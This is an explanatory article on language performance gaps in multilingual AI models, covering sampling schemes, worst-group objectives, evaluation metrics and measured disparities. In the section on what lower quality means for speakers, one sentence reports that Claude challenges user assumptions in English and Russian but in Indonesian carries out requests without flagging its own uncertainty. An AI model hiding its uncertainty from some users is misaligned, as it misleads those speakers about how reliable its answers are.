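# Performance gaps between languages in multilingual models, and whether worst-group objectives can narrow them

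## Training one model on many languages and scoring it on each

A multilingual model is a single machine-learning model that handles many languages. It uses the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for all of them, so a translation from Russian depends on the same numbers as one from Belarusian. Such models translate text, transcribe speech and answer questions. Researchers at Meta have built two systems that each cover more than 1,600 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes the one for translation, and *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the one for speech recognition.

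A multilingual model usually serves some languages much better than others. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) ran seven openly available language models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages and sorted the languages into five tiers by how much material exists in each. The mean score rose with every tier, from 0.421 for the languages with the least material to 0.696 for those with the most. High-resource languages have a lot of training data, and low-resource languages have little. The best-served and worst-served languages are those on which a given model scores highest and lowest, which are not necessarily the ones with the most and least data.

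### Why one model

Wang, Tsvetkov and Neubig (2020), in *Balancing Training for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, give two reasons for putting many languages into one model. Running one model takes far fewer resources than running a separate one for each language, and what a model learns from a high-resource language can improve it on a low-resource one (transfer). In one experiment, they train on only 4,510 sentence pairs of Belarusian alongside 208,000 of Russian, a close relative.

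Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured transfer between languages in *ATLAS*. They trained one model on a single language up to a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and a second on an equal mix of that language and a partner, then counted the tokens the second model needed to match the first model's performance on the original language. If the partner has no effect, the second model needs twice as many tokens. Needing fewer indicates transfer, and needing more indicates interference, the harm that training on one language does to another when they share parameters. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto showed marked interference with every other language in the comparison.

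Transfer also helps some abilities more than others. Alastruey and colleagues report that models can often understand a low-resource language by drawing on related languages, yet still fail to write it. They claim only "non-trivial performance" for their own system when it translates from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200, and they say it understands just over 400 sufficiently well.

### Loss, risk and the dev set

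During training the model makes a prediction for each example, and a loss function turns the quality of that prediction into a number. For text the loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred a loss of 4.6. The average loss over the data of one language is the model's risk on that language. With θ for the parameters, Dᵢ for the data of language i and ℓ for the loss on an input x with correct output y:

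Rᵢ(θ) = average of ℓ(x, y; θ) over all pairs (x, y) in Dᵢ

At each training step, the program picks a language at random according to a sampling distribution, computes the loss on a batch of examples from that language, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. Wang and colleagues show that, over many steps, this amounts to minimising a weighted mean of the languages' risks, in which each language's weight is its probability of being drawn. The choice of sampling distribution therefore determines how much each language's risk counts. In one of their datasets, Korean has 205,000 sentence pairs and Bosnian 5,640, so sampling in proportion to size draws about 36 Korean batches for every Bosnian one. Uniform sampling draws equal numbers, and temperature sampling lies between the two.

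A model can memorise its training data, so low risk on that data is weak evidence of quality. Developers therefore hold back a dev set for each language and measure risk on it. They use it to choose among checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), to tune settings and, in some methods, to change the sampling distribution during training. They compute the final scores on a separate test set. These sets can be small. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025), a study of speech recognition, used one hour of training audio per language in its main experiments, and ten minutes each for the dev and test sets.

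### Perplexity, BLEU, character error rate and accuracy

Perplexity, the standard measure for language models, is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021) caution in *Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* that perplexities of different languages are not directly comparable, because some languages are inherently harder to predict.

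BLEU scores translations, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, explains how to calculate it. The method finds the proportion of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the machine's output that also occur in a human reference translation, averages the four proportions, and multiplies the result by a penalty if the output is too short. BLEU is a rough measure, and Alastruey and colleagues object that it fails to capture whether a translation keeps the meaning. They also use learned metrics such as MetricX.

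BLEU scores are hard to compare across target languages. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 46.61 from English into French, 14.34 into Marathi and 61.21 into Burmese. The higher Burmese score does not necessarily mean that the model writes better Burmese than French. Burmese does not put spaces between words, so a scoring program has to split the text itself, and *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) warns that finer splitting can raise the score artificially. This probably explains part of the Burmese result. *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (2020) concludes that BLEU can compare models only for a fixed target language and a fixed way of splitting the text.

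Multilingual speech recognition is usually scored by character error rate (CER), the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to correct a transcript, divided by the length of the correct text. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100 percent if a model produces a lot of spurious text. The older word error rate counts words instead and works badly for many languages. In *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues (2024) give the example of a five-word Māori sentence whose transcript splits *rorohiko* into *roro hiko*. That one extra space produces a word error rate of 40 percent and a CER of 4.2 percent. They also had 20 people per language rate transcripts in English, Malayalam and Arabic, and in all three languages CER matched the raters' rankings more closely than word error rate did.

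Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 25 percent on a test with four options per question.

These measures can show that a model performs badly on a high-resource language. Wang and colleagues trained a model to translate eight languages into English, sampling each language in proportion to its data size. Korean had the most training data and a BLEU score of 16.91, while Bosnian had the least and scored 23.43. Both scores are for translation into English, which removes the main objection to comparing them, although the test sentences differ. Wang and colleagues attribute the low Korean score to how different Korean is from English and from the other languages in the set.

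### Turning many risks into one number

A model with 40 languages has 40 risks, but an optimiser needs a single quantity to minimise, and a developer needs a way to decide which of two models is better. An aggregation rule is a formula that combines the per-language values into one number. Developers use such a rule in the training loss, in the dev-set signal that steers training or selects a checkpoint, and in the score they report. The three rules need not be the same, and in practice they often differ.

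| Study | Training loss | Dev-set signal | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mean of the risks, with weights that the method adjusts | Equal mean of the dev risks, which steers the weights | BLEU for each language and on average |
| Michel and colleagues, group DRO run | Highest risk | Average dev loss, which selects the checkpoint | Average and worst perplexity |
| Bartelds and colleagues | Risks under weights that grow with a language's loss | CER of the worst-served language, which selects the checkpoint | Worst and average CER |

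Group DRO, in the second row, trains against the group with the highest loss. Choosing its checkpoint by the average may discard the checkpoint that did best on the worst-served language, so a weak result from such a run may reflect the choice of checkpoint as well as the training loss. The measure can also change between columns. Wang and colleagues train on a likelihood-based loss but report BLEU, and they state that they assume the two are correlated.

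Researchers mostly use one of four aggregation rules. Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the risks on n languages and N₁, …, Nₙ the number of training examples in each. Let R₍₁₎ ≥ R₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ R₍ₙ₎ be the same risks sorted from highest to lowest. Suppose that model A has risks 1, 1, 1 and 3 on four languages, and model B has 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. For the first rule, suppose also that the fourth language supplies 1 percent of the data and the others 33 percent each.

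| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weighted by data | (N₁R₁ + … + NₙRₙ) / (N₁ + … + Nₙ) | 1.02 | 1.505 | A |
| Equal mean over languages | (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n | 1.5 | 1.625 | A |
| Mean of the k worst, here k = 2 | (R₍₁₎ + … + R₍ₖ₎) / k | 2 | 1.75 | B |
| Maximum | R₍₁₎ | 3 | 2 | B |

The two means at the top are average objectives. The other two are worst-group objectives, which count only the languages with the highest risk. The mean of the k worst is the equal mean when k = n and the maximum when k = 1. Wang and colleagues tried a rule of this type on their dev sets, averaging over the four of their eight languages with the worst perplexity.

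Going from A to B makes three languages worse by 0.5 each and the fourth better by 1, so B is worse under an equal mean. Fixed weights can rank B higher, as the maximum does, if the fourth language carries more than a third of the total weight, but someone has to know beforehand which language needs that weight. The maximum doesn't require this knowledge. Michel and colleagues write it as the largest weighted mean of the risks over all choices of weights, which is reached by putting all the weight on whichever language is currently worst.

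Which model has the better mean also depends on the measure. If the risks in the example are losses per token, the perplexities of A are about 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 and 20.1, with a mean of 7.1, and those of B are about 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 7.4, with a mean of 5.2. B has the lower mean perplexity even though A has the lower mean loss, because taking the exponential increases large losses more than small ones. B has the lower maximum on both measures.

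An average that weights every language equally can reveal poor performance on the worst-served languages. On a benchmark of 81 languages, Keren and colleagues found an average character error rate of 22.6 percent for Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's speech model, against 5.6 percent for their own largest model. On eight high-resource languages, however, Whisper was slightly better, at 2.0 percent against 2.4. Its average over the 81 languages is high mainly because many of them are poorly supported and have very high error rates.

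### A narrower gap and a higher lowest score

The gap in risk between the best-served and worst-served languages is 2 in model A and 0.5 in model B. A third model, C, with a risk of 3 on all four languages would have a gap of zero and so beat both by this measure. Compared with A, however, C's risk would be much higher on three languages and no lower on the fourth.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off groups worse off. They object to doing this when no one else benefits. The step from A to B is different if reducing the fourth language's risk by 1 requires increasing the risk for each of the other three by 0.5. If a model with risks of 1, 1, 1 and 2 were achievable, those increases would be needless too.

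Raising the lowest score, or lowering the highest risk, is thus a separate aim from narrowing the gap. A rule that minimises the gap picks C. A rule that minimises the highest risk neither rewards nor penalises levelling down, so A and C tie at 3. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) adds a condition that breaks the tie in favour of A by ruling out any outcome in which some group's accuracy could rise without a loss to the worst-off group.

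Like the gap and other common measures of inequality, the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, shows perfect parity for a model that is equally bad in every language, as Uppadhyay and colleagues point out. Higher aggregate performance does not always come with smaller disparities, according to work by Hu and colleagues cited in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026).

Even a report of the worst score should include each language's score, because the language in last place can change. In one of Bartelds and colleagues' experiments, the worst character error rate (CER) fell from 34.2 to 31.3 percent. Korean, which started with the worst rate, improved to 27.6 percent, while Khmer stayed at 31.3 percent and moved into last place.

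## How averaging leaves some languages behind

Suppose a model serves three languages that supply 90, 9 and 1 percent of the training data, and training minimises the mean risk weighted by data:

R = 0.90 R₁ + 0.09 R₂ + 0.01 R₃

A change to the parameters that raises the risk on the smallest language by 0.5 adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to R. If the same change lowers the risk on the largest language by 0.006, it subtracts 0.90 × 0.006 = 0.0054. R falls by 0.0004, so the model has improved by this measure. If both languages started with a perplexity of 10, the smallest language's perplexity rises to 16.5 and the largest's falls to 9.94.

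One unit of risk on the largest language offsets 90 units on the smallest. This ratio also determines where training stops. Suppose a further change would lower the smallest language's risk, R₃, by 0.08 and raise the largest's, R₁, by only 0.001. Many people would consider that an improvement, but it takes 0.0008 off R and adds 0.0009, so an optimiser that minimises R will not make the change. Sampling the languages more evenly lowers the ratio, which reaches one to one when the weights are equal.

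### Related languages and outliers

Weighting all languages equally can still favour some of them, because languages come in families. Michel and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which each language is a point on a plane, the model's output is another point, and the risk on a language is the squared distance from its point to the model's. Most of the languages are close together, and one is far away.

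In a simpler version, ten languages lie on a line, nine at −1 and the tenth at +1. The equal mean of the risks is lowest when the model is at −0.8, where each of the nine has a risk of 0.04 and the tenth has a risk of 3.24. Moving the model to 0 would give every language a risk of 1, but it would raise the mean from 0.36 to 1. Although each language has the same weight, the cluster of nine has 90 percent of the total, much like the largest language in the first example.

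Michel and colleagues expect the same thing to happen when many of a model's languages are Indo-European. Minimising the equal mean then favours those languages at the expense of typologically distinct ones, such as Mandarin and Finnish.

### Why languages compete

The weights matter because the languages share parameters, so a training step for one language also changes the risk on the others. If each language had its own parameters, R would be a sum of separate terms, and minimising it would minimise every term, however small its weight.

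Michel and colleagues approximate the size of this effect. Let gᵢ be the gradient of language i's loss, the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. A training step of size λ on language j moves the parameters against gⱼ, which changes the loss on language i by about −λ gᵢ·gⱼ. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, the product is positive and the loss on i falls, which is called transfer. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the loss on i rises, which is called interference.

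Even slight interference can outweigh a small language's own training. In the three-language example, let every gradient have length 1, let g₁·g₃ = −0.1, and let the middle language have no effect on the other two. One step on the weighted mean changes the smallest language's risk by

−λ (0.90 × (−0.1) + 0.01 × 1) = +0.08λ

The language's risk rises even though its data is in the mix. With equal weights, the risk would fall by 0.3λ despite the same conflict.

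A conflict between two languages at one training step need not last, because a model with enough parameters may eventually reach a setting that works well for both. But when the model runs short of capacity, which is roughly how much a model of a given size can learn, lowering the risk on one language requires raising it on another.

### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau and colleagues coined the term "curse of multilinguality" in 2020, in the work that produced XLM-R, a model trained on text in 100 languages. They found that adding languages to a model of fixed size improves its performance across languages up to a point and then lowers it. Later descriptions differ on which languages get worse. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes languages competing for parameters, which harms high-resource languages, while low-resource languages benefit from transfer.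 A survey, *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024), describes performance eventually declining in all languages.

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang and colleagues studied 250 languages and looked at low-resource and high-resource languages separately. Adding a billion tokens of other languages hurt performance in a high-resource language about as much as removing 63 percent of that language's own data. In their smallest models the figure was 88 percent, which suggests that model capacity was the constraint. Similar languages tended to help when the target language had little data, but when it had a lot, they did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones, which surprised the researchers.

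Some later studies of language models have found a milder effect, or none. Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula to their training runs, with one exponent for how the capacity needed grows with the number of languages and another for how the data needed in each language changes. The exponents were 0.11 and −0.04, so adding languages requires somewhat more capacity but slightly less data in each language. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that adding languages while holding the amount of English fixed did not hurt performance in English. It attributes the curse to limited capacity and to the quality and distribution of the data.

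*Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) compares four models, each trained on 515 billion tokens. The first was trained on English alone, and the others added French, German and Spanish in turn. Scores in English, French and German stayed stable as languages were added. This is a weak test of the curse of multilinguality because it covers only four European languages, and the French, German and Spanish text was translated from the English.

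The effect is much larger in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), a study of converting informal spelling into standard spelling. Performance peaked at two or three languages on average and had fallen by about 40 percent at 12, even though each added language increased the total amount of training data. With the total held fixed, performance fell by about 52 percent. The experiment does not separate the effects of too few parameters, less training on each language, and interference.

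There is also a theoretical argument that the curse is not inevitable. Language models represent words and sentences as embeddings, which are lists of numbers. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of the embedding space only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its quality. If the requirement were exactly proportional to the logarithm, going from 10 languages to 1,000 would triple it. The proof shows that a good arrangement exists, but training may not find it, and the paper reports a curse in practice that varies with data, compute and evaluation method.

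These results are compatible if performance depends more on the capacity available to each language, and how well training uses it, than on the number of languages. They also show that a language left behind by averaging is not necessarily worse off than it would be in a monolingual model. A low-resource language often gains from joining a multilingual model, but the same model could have served its speakers better if training had weighted the languages differently.

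### How large the gaps are

Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven models from Alibaba, Cohere, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam, ranging from 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters. Nine of the benchmarks test understanding and knowledge, and six test reasoning.

The researchers first checked whether the gaps could be noise. For each benchmark they ranked the languages by each model's scores and measured how far the rankings agreed, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. With m models and k languages,

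W = χ² / (m(k − 1))

where χ² comes from the Friedman test and grows as the languages' average ranks move apart. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, χ² was 297.1 for 62 languages, so W = 297.1 / (7 × 61) = 0.70. Across the benchmarks W ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, with a median of about 0.75, and the test rejected equal ranks every time. Different models mostly do badly on the same languages.

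From the tier with the least material to the tier with the most, mean scores rose from 0.432 to 0.680 on understanding and from 0.382 to 0.714 on reasoning. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in the languages they include, which could distort these means. Uppadhyay and colleagues therefore also standardised the scores within each benchmark, and all ten pairwise differences between tiers were still statistically significant in both groups. The gap appears in every model:

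| Model | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 0.244 | 0.448 | 0.204 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.459 | 0.680 | 0.221 |
| Sarvam-105B | 0.514 | 0.747 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.513 | 0.806 | 0.293 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 0.473 | 0.808 | 0.335 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | 0.288 | 0.658 | 0.370 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.361 | 0.735 | 0.374 |

Sarvam-30B has the narrowest gap but also the lowest score in every tier, so judging a model by its gap alone can be misleading.

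Uppadhyay and colleagues then modelled each score as the sum of an overall mean, separate effects for benchmark, language and model, and noise. The language effects had a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points on understanding and 8.8 on reasoning. Script, language family, resource tier and distance from English together explained 79 percent of the variance between languages on understanding and 92 percent on reasoning, though the uncertainty is considerable (57 to 93 percent and 73 to 99 percent). The strongest predictor in the full analysis was how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembled its representation of English. Each standard deviation increase in this similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning.

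These correlations do not establish that averaging caused the gaps. With all the predictors included, the separate effect of resource tier was positive on reasoning but not clearly different from zero on understanding. The developers do not disclose how much of each language they trained on, so outsiders cannot check how closely the gaps follow the weights in the training objective.

### Better models and fairer models

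Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, analysed 1,364 published scores of 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. Comparing raw scores would have been misleading, because some datasets are easier than others and each covers different languages. They estimated instead what a typical model would score for each language ℓ on each task t, and called this the performance potential:

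PP(ℓ, t) = μ + α(ℓ) + β(t)

Here μ is a baseline, α(ℓ) is the effect of the language and β(t) is the effect of the task. The performance realisation ratio is a model's actual score divided by this potential. A model that scores 50 where the potential is 40 has a ratio of 1.25. A model's mean ratio measures its overall performance. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its ratios divided by their mean, measures how unevenly it performs.

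GPT-4 had a mean ratio of 1.07 and a coefficient of variation of 0.23. The much older mBERT had a slightly lower mean, 1.04, and a lower coefficient, 0.19. Higher overall performance therefore does not necessarily mean greater fairness, but the two can improve together, as they did across three successive OpenAI models. From text-davinci-003 to GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, the mean ratio rose from 0.68 to 0.85 to 1.07 and the coefficient of variation fell from 0.46 to 0.25 to 0.23. Translating the test questions into English before giving them to GPT-4 cut the coefficient further, to 0.10, and raised the mean slightly.

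The ratio is limited as a measure of fairness because the potential is based on how existing models perform. On a task of average difficulty, Hu and colleagues put the potential of Dutch at about 80 and that of Wolof at about 23. A model with exactly those scores would have a ratio of 1 in both languages, and so no measured disparity. The ratio measures whether a model departs from the usual gap between languages, so it does not capture a gap that all models share. Hu and colleagues chose this approach deliberately, defining a fair model as one that lets each language reach what is realistically achievable with current resources, since equal scores are often out of reach.

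### Per-language scores for the newest models

All of the models in that analysis date from before 2024, and the strongest models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of product documentation, gives scores from November 2026 on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same Claude model's score in English. The table shows five of the 14 other languages on the page:

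| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

In a June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, the best Claude model reached 80.3 percent of its English score in Yoruba, and the weakest reached 52.7 percent. The gap has since almost closed for Fable 5.2 but is still large for Haiku 5.5. Part of the change may come from the test, because the earlier figures used a different translation of the questions.

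Reporting scores as percentages of the English score can also make a gap look smaller than it is. If a model answered 95 percent of the questions correctly in English and its Yoruba score were 98.5 percent of that, it would answer 93.6 percent correctly in Yoruba. Its error rate would be 5 percent in English and 6.4 percent in Yoruba, an increase of more than a quarter.

Anthropic's page may not include the worst-served language in Global-MMLU. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, lists Igbo and Chichewa among the test's low-resource languages, and neither appears on that page. The system card gives only the average score over all 42 languages, which rose from 93.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 94.0 percent. The average would rise by the same 0.4 points if 41 languages improved by 0.9 points each and one fell by 20. Averaging can hide such a loss in reported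 results, just as it can permit one during training.

### What lower quality means for speakers

People who use a worst-served language get more wrong answers to comparable questions. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven models on understanding benchmarks and found that, on average, 57 percent of answers were wrong in the lowest tier of languages, compared with 32 percent in the highest. Users may also get less warning of mistakes. According to a newsletter by hilaryan (2026), in *One Model, Many Personalities*, Anthropic found that Claude tends to challenge a user's assumptions in English and Russian, but in Indonesian it carries out the request without flagging its own uncertainty. Indonesian is close to parity with English in Anthropic's table, so a model can be about as accurate in two languages and still treat their users differently. It is harder to establish how much such differences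 affect people's lives. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume that a higher score makes a model more useful, but rarely test this.

### Translated, small and missing test sets

Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones, and a poor translation can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the model. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine translations of the same questions. Languages mostly ranked similarly in both versions, but individual scores could be much higher or lower with machine translation. Aya-101, an open multilingual model, answered 94 percent of the questions correctly in a human-translated Burmese test about story endings and 86 percent in the machine-translated version. On a Quechua test of cause and effect, XLM-R scored 49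 percent with human translation, about what guessing would give, and 59 percent with machine translation.

Machine translation is also worst for the languages with the fewest human-made tests. The system that Rajaee and colleagues used averaged 52.5 for high-resource languages and 40.3 for languages missing from XLM-R's training data, on a scale that measures overlap with human translations. Poor translation weakens the evidence from Kendall's W too. Agreement between models rules out random differences among them, but a badly translated test would also produce agreement by lowering every model's score in that language.

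Small test sets create a different problem, which affects the lowest score most. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50 percent in each of 60 languages, and each test has 100 questions. Chance alone will typically put the lowest score near 38 percent and the highest near 62. That 24-point gap would be entirely noise, and a different language would probably come last on a new set of questions.

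Gaps in coverage can distort comparisons further. Haitian Creole appeared in only one of the datasets that Hu and colleagues used, and that dataset was easy for models. The language ranked tenth out of 53 by a simple average of reported scores, but 34th by their estimate of its potential, which adjusts for the difficulty of each task.

The languages in benchmarks are not typical of the rest. Rajaee and colleagues machine-translated four tests, each originally covering 7 to 15 languages, into 198 languages. They found that results on the original languages overestimated performance on low-resource languages by up to 4 percentage points and underestimated it on high-resource ones. Even 198 languages are less than 3 percent of the world's total. Each model was also tested only on languages whose scripts appeared in its training data. For one model, BLOOMZ, this left 168 languages and excluded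 some of those it was least likely to handle.

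## The case for averaging over rebalanced data

Languages with little data have little effect on a mean loss weighted by data. A developer can keep the mean and raise those languages' weights by sampling them more often during training. This needs no new optimiser and adds no computation to a training step. Its defenders argue that well-chosen sampling rates work as well as more elaborate methods, and that developers should use any extra computing power to train a larger model.

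### Temperature sampling

If language i supplies a share pᵢ of the training data, temperature sampling draws it with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / (p₁^(1/τ) + … + pₙ^(1/τ))

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it cancels when one compares two languages:

qᵢ / qⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 this ratio equals the ratio of the data sizes, so sampling is proportional. As τ grows, the exponent approaches 0 and every ratio approaches 1, so sampling becomes nearly uniform. *Evaluating the Cross-Lingual Effectiveness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes τ = 100 as almost uniform and uses τ = 5 as a compromise.

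The three languages have shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At τ = 5 the formula uses the fifth roots of these shares, 0.979, 0.618 and 0.398, which sum to 1.995. Dividing each root by the sum gives 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20.

| τ | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 90 |
| 1.43 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 23 |
| 3.33 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 3.9 |
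| 5 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| ∞ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

At τ = 5, one unit of risk on the largest language offsets 2.5 units on the smallest, compared with 90 under proportional sampling. An optimiser would therefore reject the change that sacrificed the smallest language and accept the one that helped it with little harm to the largest, reversing both earlier outcomes.

There is no agreed value of τ. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of five multilingual models: 1.43 for mBERT and XLM-E, 2 for XLM, and 3.33 for XLM-R and mT5. The best value can also differ between two kinds of data in the same model. *Language-Aware Multilingual Machine Translation with Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) uses τ = 1 for translated sentence pairs and 10/7 for text in a single language. In speech recognition, Keren and colleagues used a test that groups languages by resources.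 Uniform sampling gave the best results, and no upsampling was by far the worst setting for low-resource languages. A developer therefore has to tune τ for each new setting.

A more basic objection is that the formula depends only on data size. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, Korean had the most data but a low score, and any τ above 1 would have reduced its share of training.

The formula also doesn't account for how similar the languages are. If the ten languages on a line have equally large corpora, every τ gives them equal weights, and the outlier's risk stays high. Giving the outlier half the total weight would move the model to 0, where all ten risks are equal. A weighted mean can therefore reach the same solution as a worst-group objective, but in this case no value of τ produces the necessary weights.

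### Repetition and the UniMax cap

Oversampling a small language means repeating its data. Suppose training on the three languages draws as many tokens as the whole corpus contains. At τ = 5, the model trains on the smallest language's text 20 times and never uses 45 percent of the largest language's text. With enough repetition, the model overfits. It memorises particular sentences from the small corpus, and its risk on new text in that language starts to rise.

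Real corpora are far more unequal. In mC4, a web corpus covering about 100 languages, English has over 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba. Chung and colleagues calculate that with τ = 3.33 and a budget of a trillion tokens, text in the smallest languages repeats more than 100 times. They trained models of three sizes this way and tracked the loss on held-out Yoruba text. In a shorter run, the smallest model showed no obvious overfitting, the middle one overfit a little, and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, overfit a lot. In a run four times as long, even the smallest began to overfit after about 300,000 steps. Chung and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have missed the problem because those studies used smaller models or shorter training.

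Small web corpora also tend to contain more errors. An audit cited by Chung and colleagues found that only 40 percent of the documents labelled Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the remaining tenth were not language. Oversampling a small corpus repeats its errors along with its good text.

Chung and colleagues' method, UniMax, divides the training budget among languages as evenly as possible without repeating any language's text more than a set number of times. It goes through the languages from smallest to largest, and calculates each one's share by dividing the remaining budget by the number of languages left. If a language has too little text to fill its share within the repetition cap, it gets as much as the cap allows, and the rest of its share goes to the larger languages.

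Suppose the three corpora contain 900, 90 and 10 billion characters, the budget is 300 billion, and the cap is five passes. An equal share would be 100 billion, but the smallest language can supply only 50 billion. The other two split the remaining 250 billion equally, so the final shares are 42, 42 and 17 percent. With a budget of 3,000 billion, the smallest language still gets 50 billion, which is now less than 2 percent of the total. The middle one reaches its cap at 450 billion, and the largest gets the remaining 2,500 billion. Under a fixed cap, longer training moves the mixture back towards proportional sampling.

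On TyDi QA, a question-answering test in nine languages, a model trained with UniMax scored 83.1, compared with 82.8 for τ = 3.33 and 81.2 for τ = 1. In the largest models, English made up 47.7 percent of training under proportional sampling and about 1 percent under UniMax, yet English scores were only 1 percent better under proportional sampling. Chung and colleagues attribute this to transfer from the other languages. Caps of one, five and ten passes gave scores of 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8, so the exact cap mattered little there. Each sampling method had its own token vocabulary, so the results don't isolate the effect of sampling.

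Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) found that UniMax did no better than temperature sampling with τ = 3.33 on five languages (*Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*).

### Whether fixed weights are enough

Temperature sampling and UniMax fix the language weights before training starts. Many researchers have instead proposed multitask optimisers, algorithms that adjust the task weights or gradients at every step to reduce conflict between tasks. In a multilingual model, each language or language pair is a task. PCGrad, for example, removes the part of each task's gradient that points against another task's gradient. MGDA looks for a step that lowers every task's loss.

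The theoretical case for fixed weights rests on Pareto optimality. A model is Pareto optimal if no achievable model does better on one language without doing worse on another, and the Pareto front is the set of all such models. A model that minimises a weighted mean of the languages' losses, with positive weights, must be on the front, because a model that was better on one language and no worse on the rest would have a lower mean. If the losses are convex functions of the parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped), every model on the front also minimises a weighted mean for some set of fixed weights, so no algorithm can beat well-chosen weights. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so whether another algorithm can do better is an empirical question.

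Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared fixed-weight training with five multitask optimisers on translation from English. They trained each model on French (41 million examples) paired with Chinese (26 million), German (4.5 million) or Romanian (610,000). For the fixed-weight models, they varied the French sampling rate from 10 to 90 percent and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other. The models trained with multitask optimisers used the same batch size and number of steps.

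For Chinese and German, every optimiser ended up on the same curve as the fixed weights. The optimisers' weights barely moved during most of the runs, so they behaved much like fixed weights. For Romanian, however, a single fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test loss on both languages. The optimisers chose nearly equal weights and did significantly worse on the test data, which Xin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the small Romanian corpus.

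The optimisers were also slow, because computing a separate gradient for each task cut training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. When Xin and colleagues instead used the same computing time to train a model with four times as many layers and fixed task weights, the whole trade-off curve improved.

They also suggest that earlier papers may have reported gains for new methods only because the fixed-weight models used for comparison were poorly tuned. Researchers often try only three widely spaced learning rates. In a simulation of such searches, the choice of rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as retraining with different random seeds.

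Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion without tuning the weights. They minimised the plain sum of the task losses and added standard regularisation, which limits overfitting by, for example, penalising large parameters or randomly switching off parts of the network during training. No optimiser consistently beat this baseline on three image benchmarks or on simulated robot tasks. On a benchmark with 40 labels per face photograph, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the baseline. Without the added regularisation, the optimisers delayed overfitting much as a penalty on large parameters does, and Kurin and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the optimisers' reported advantage.

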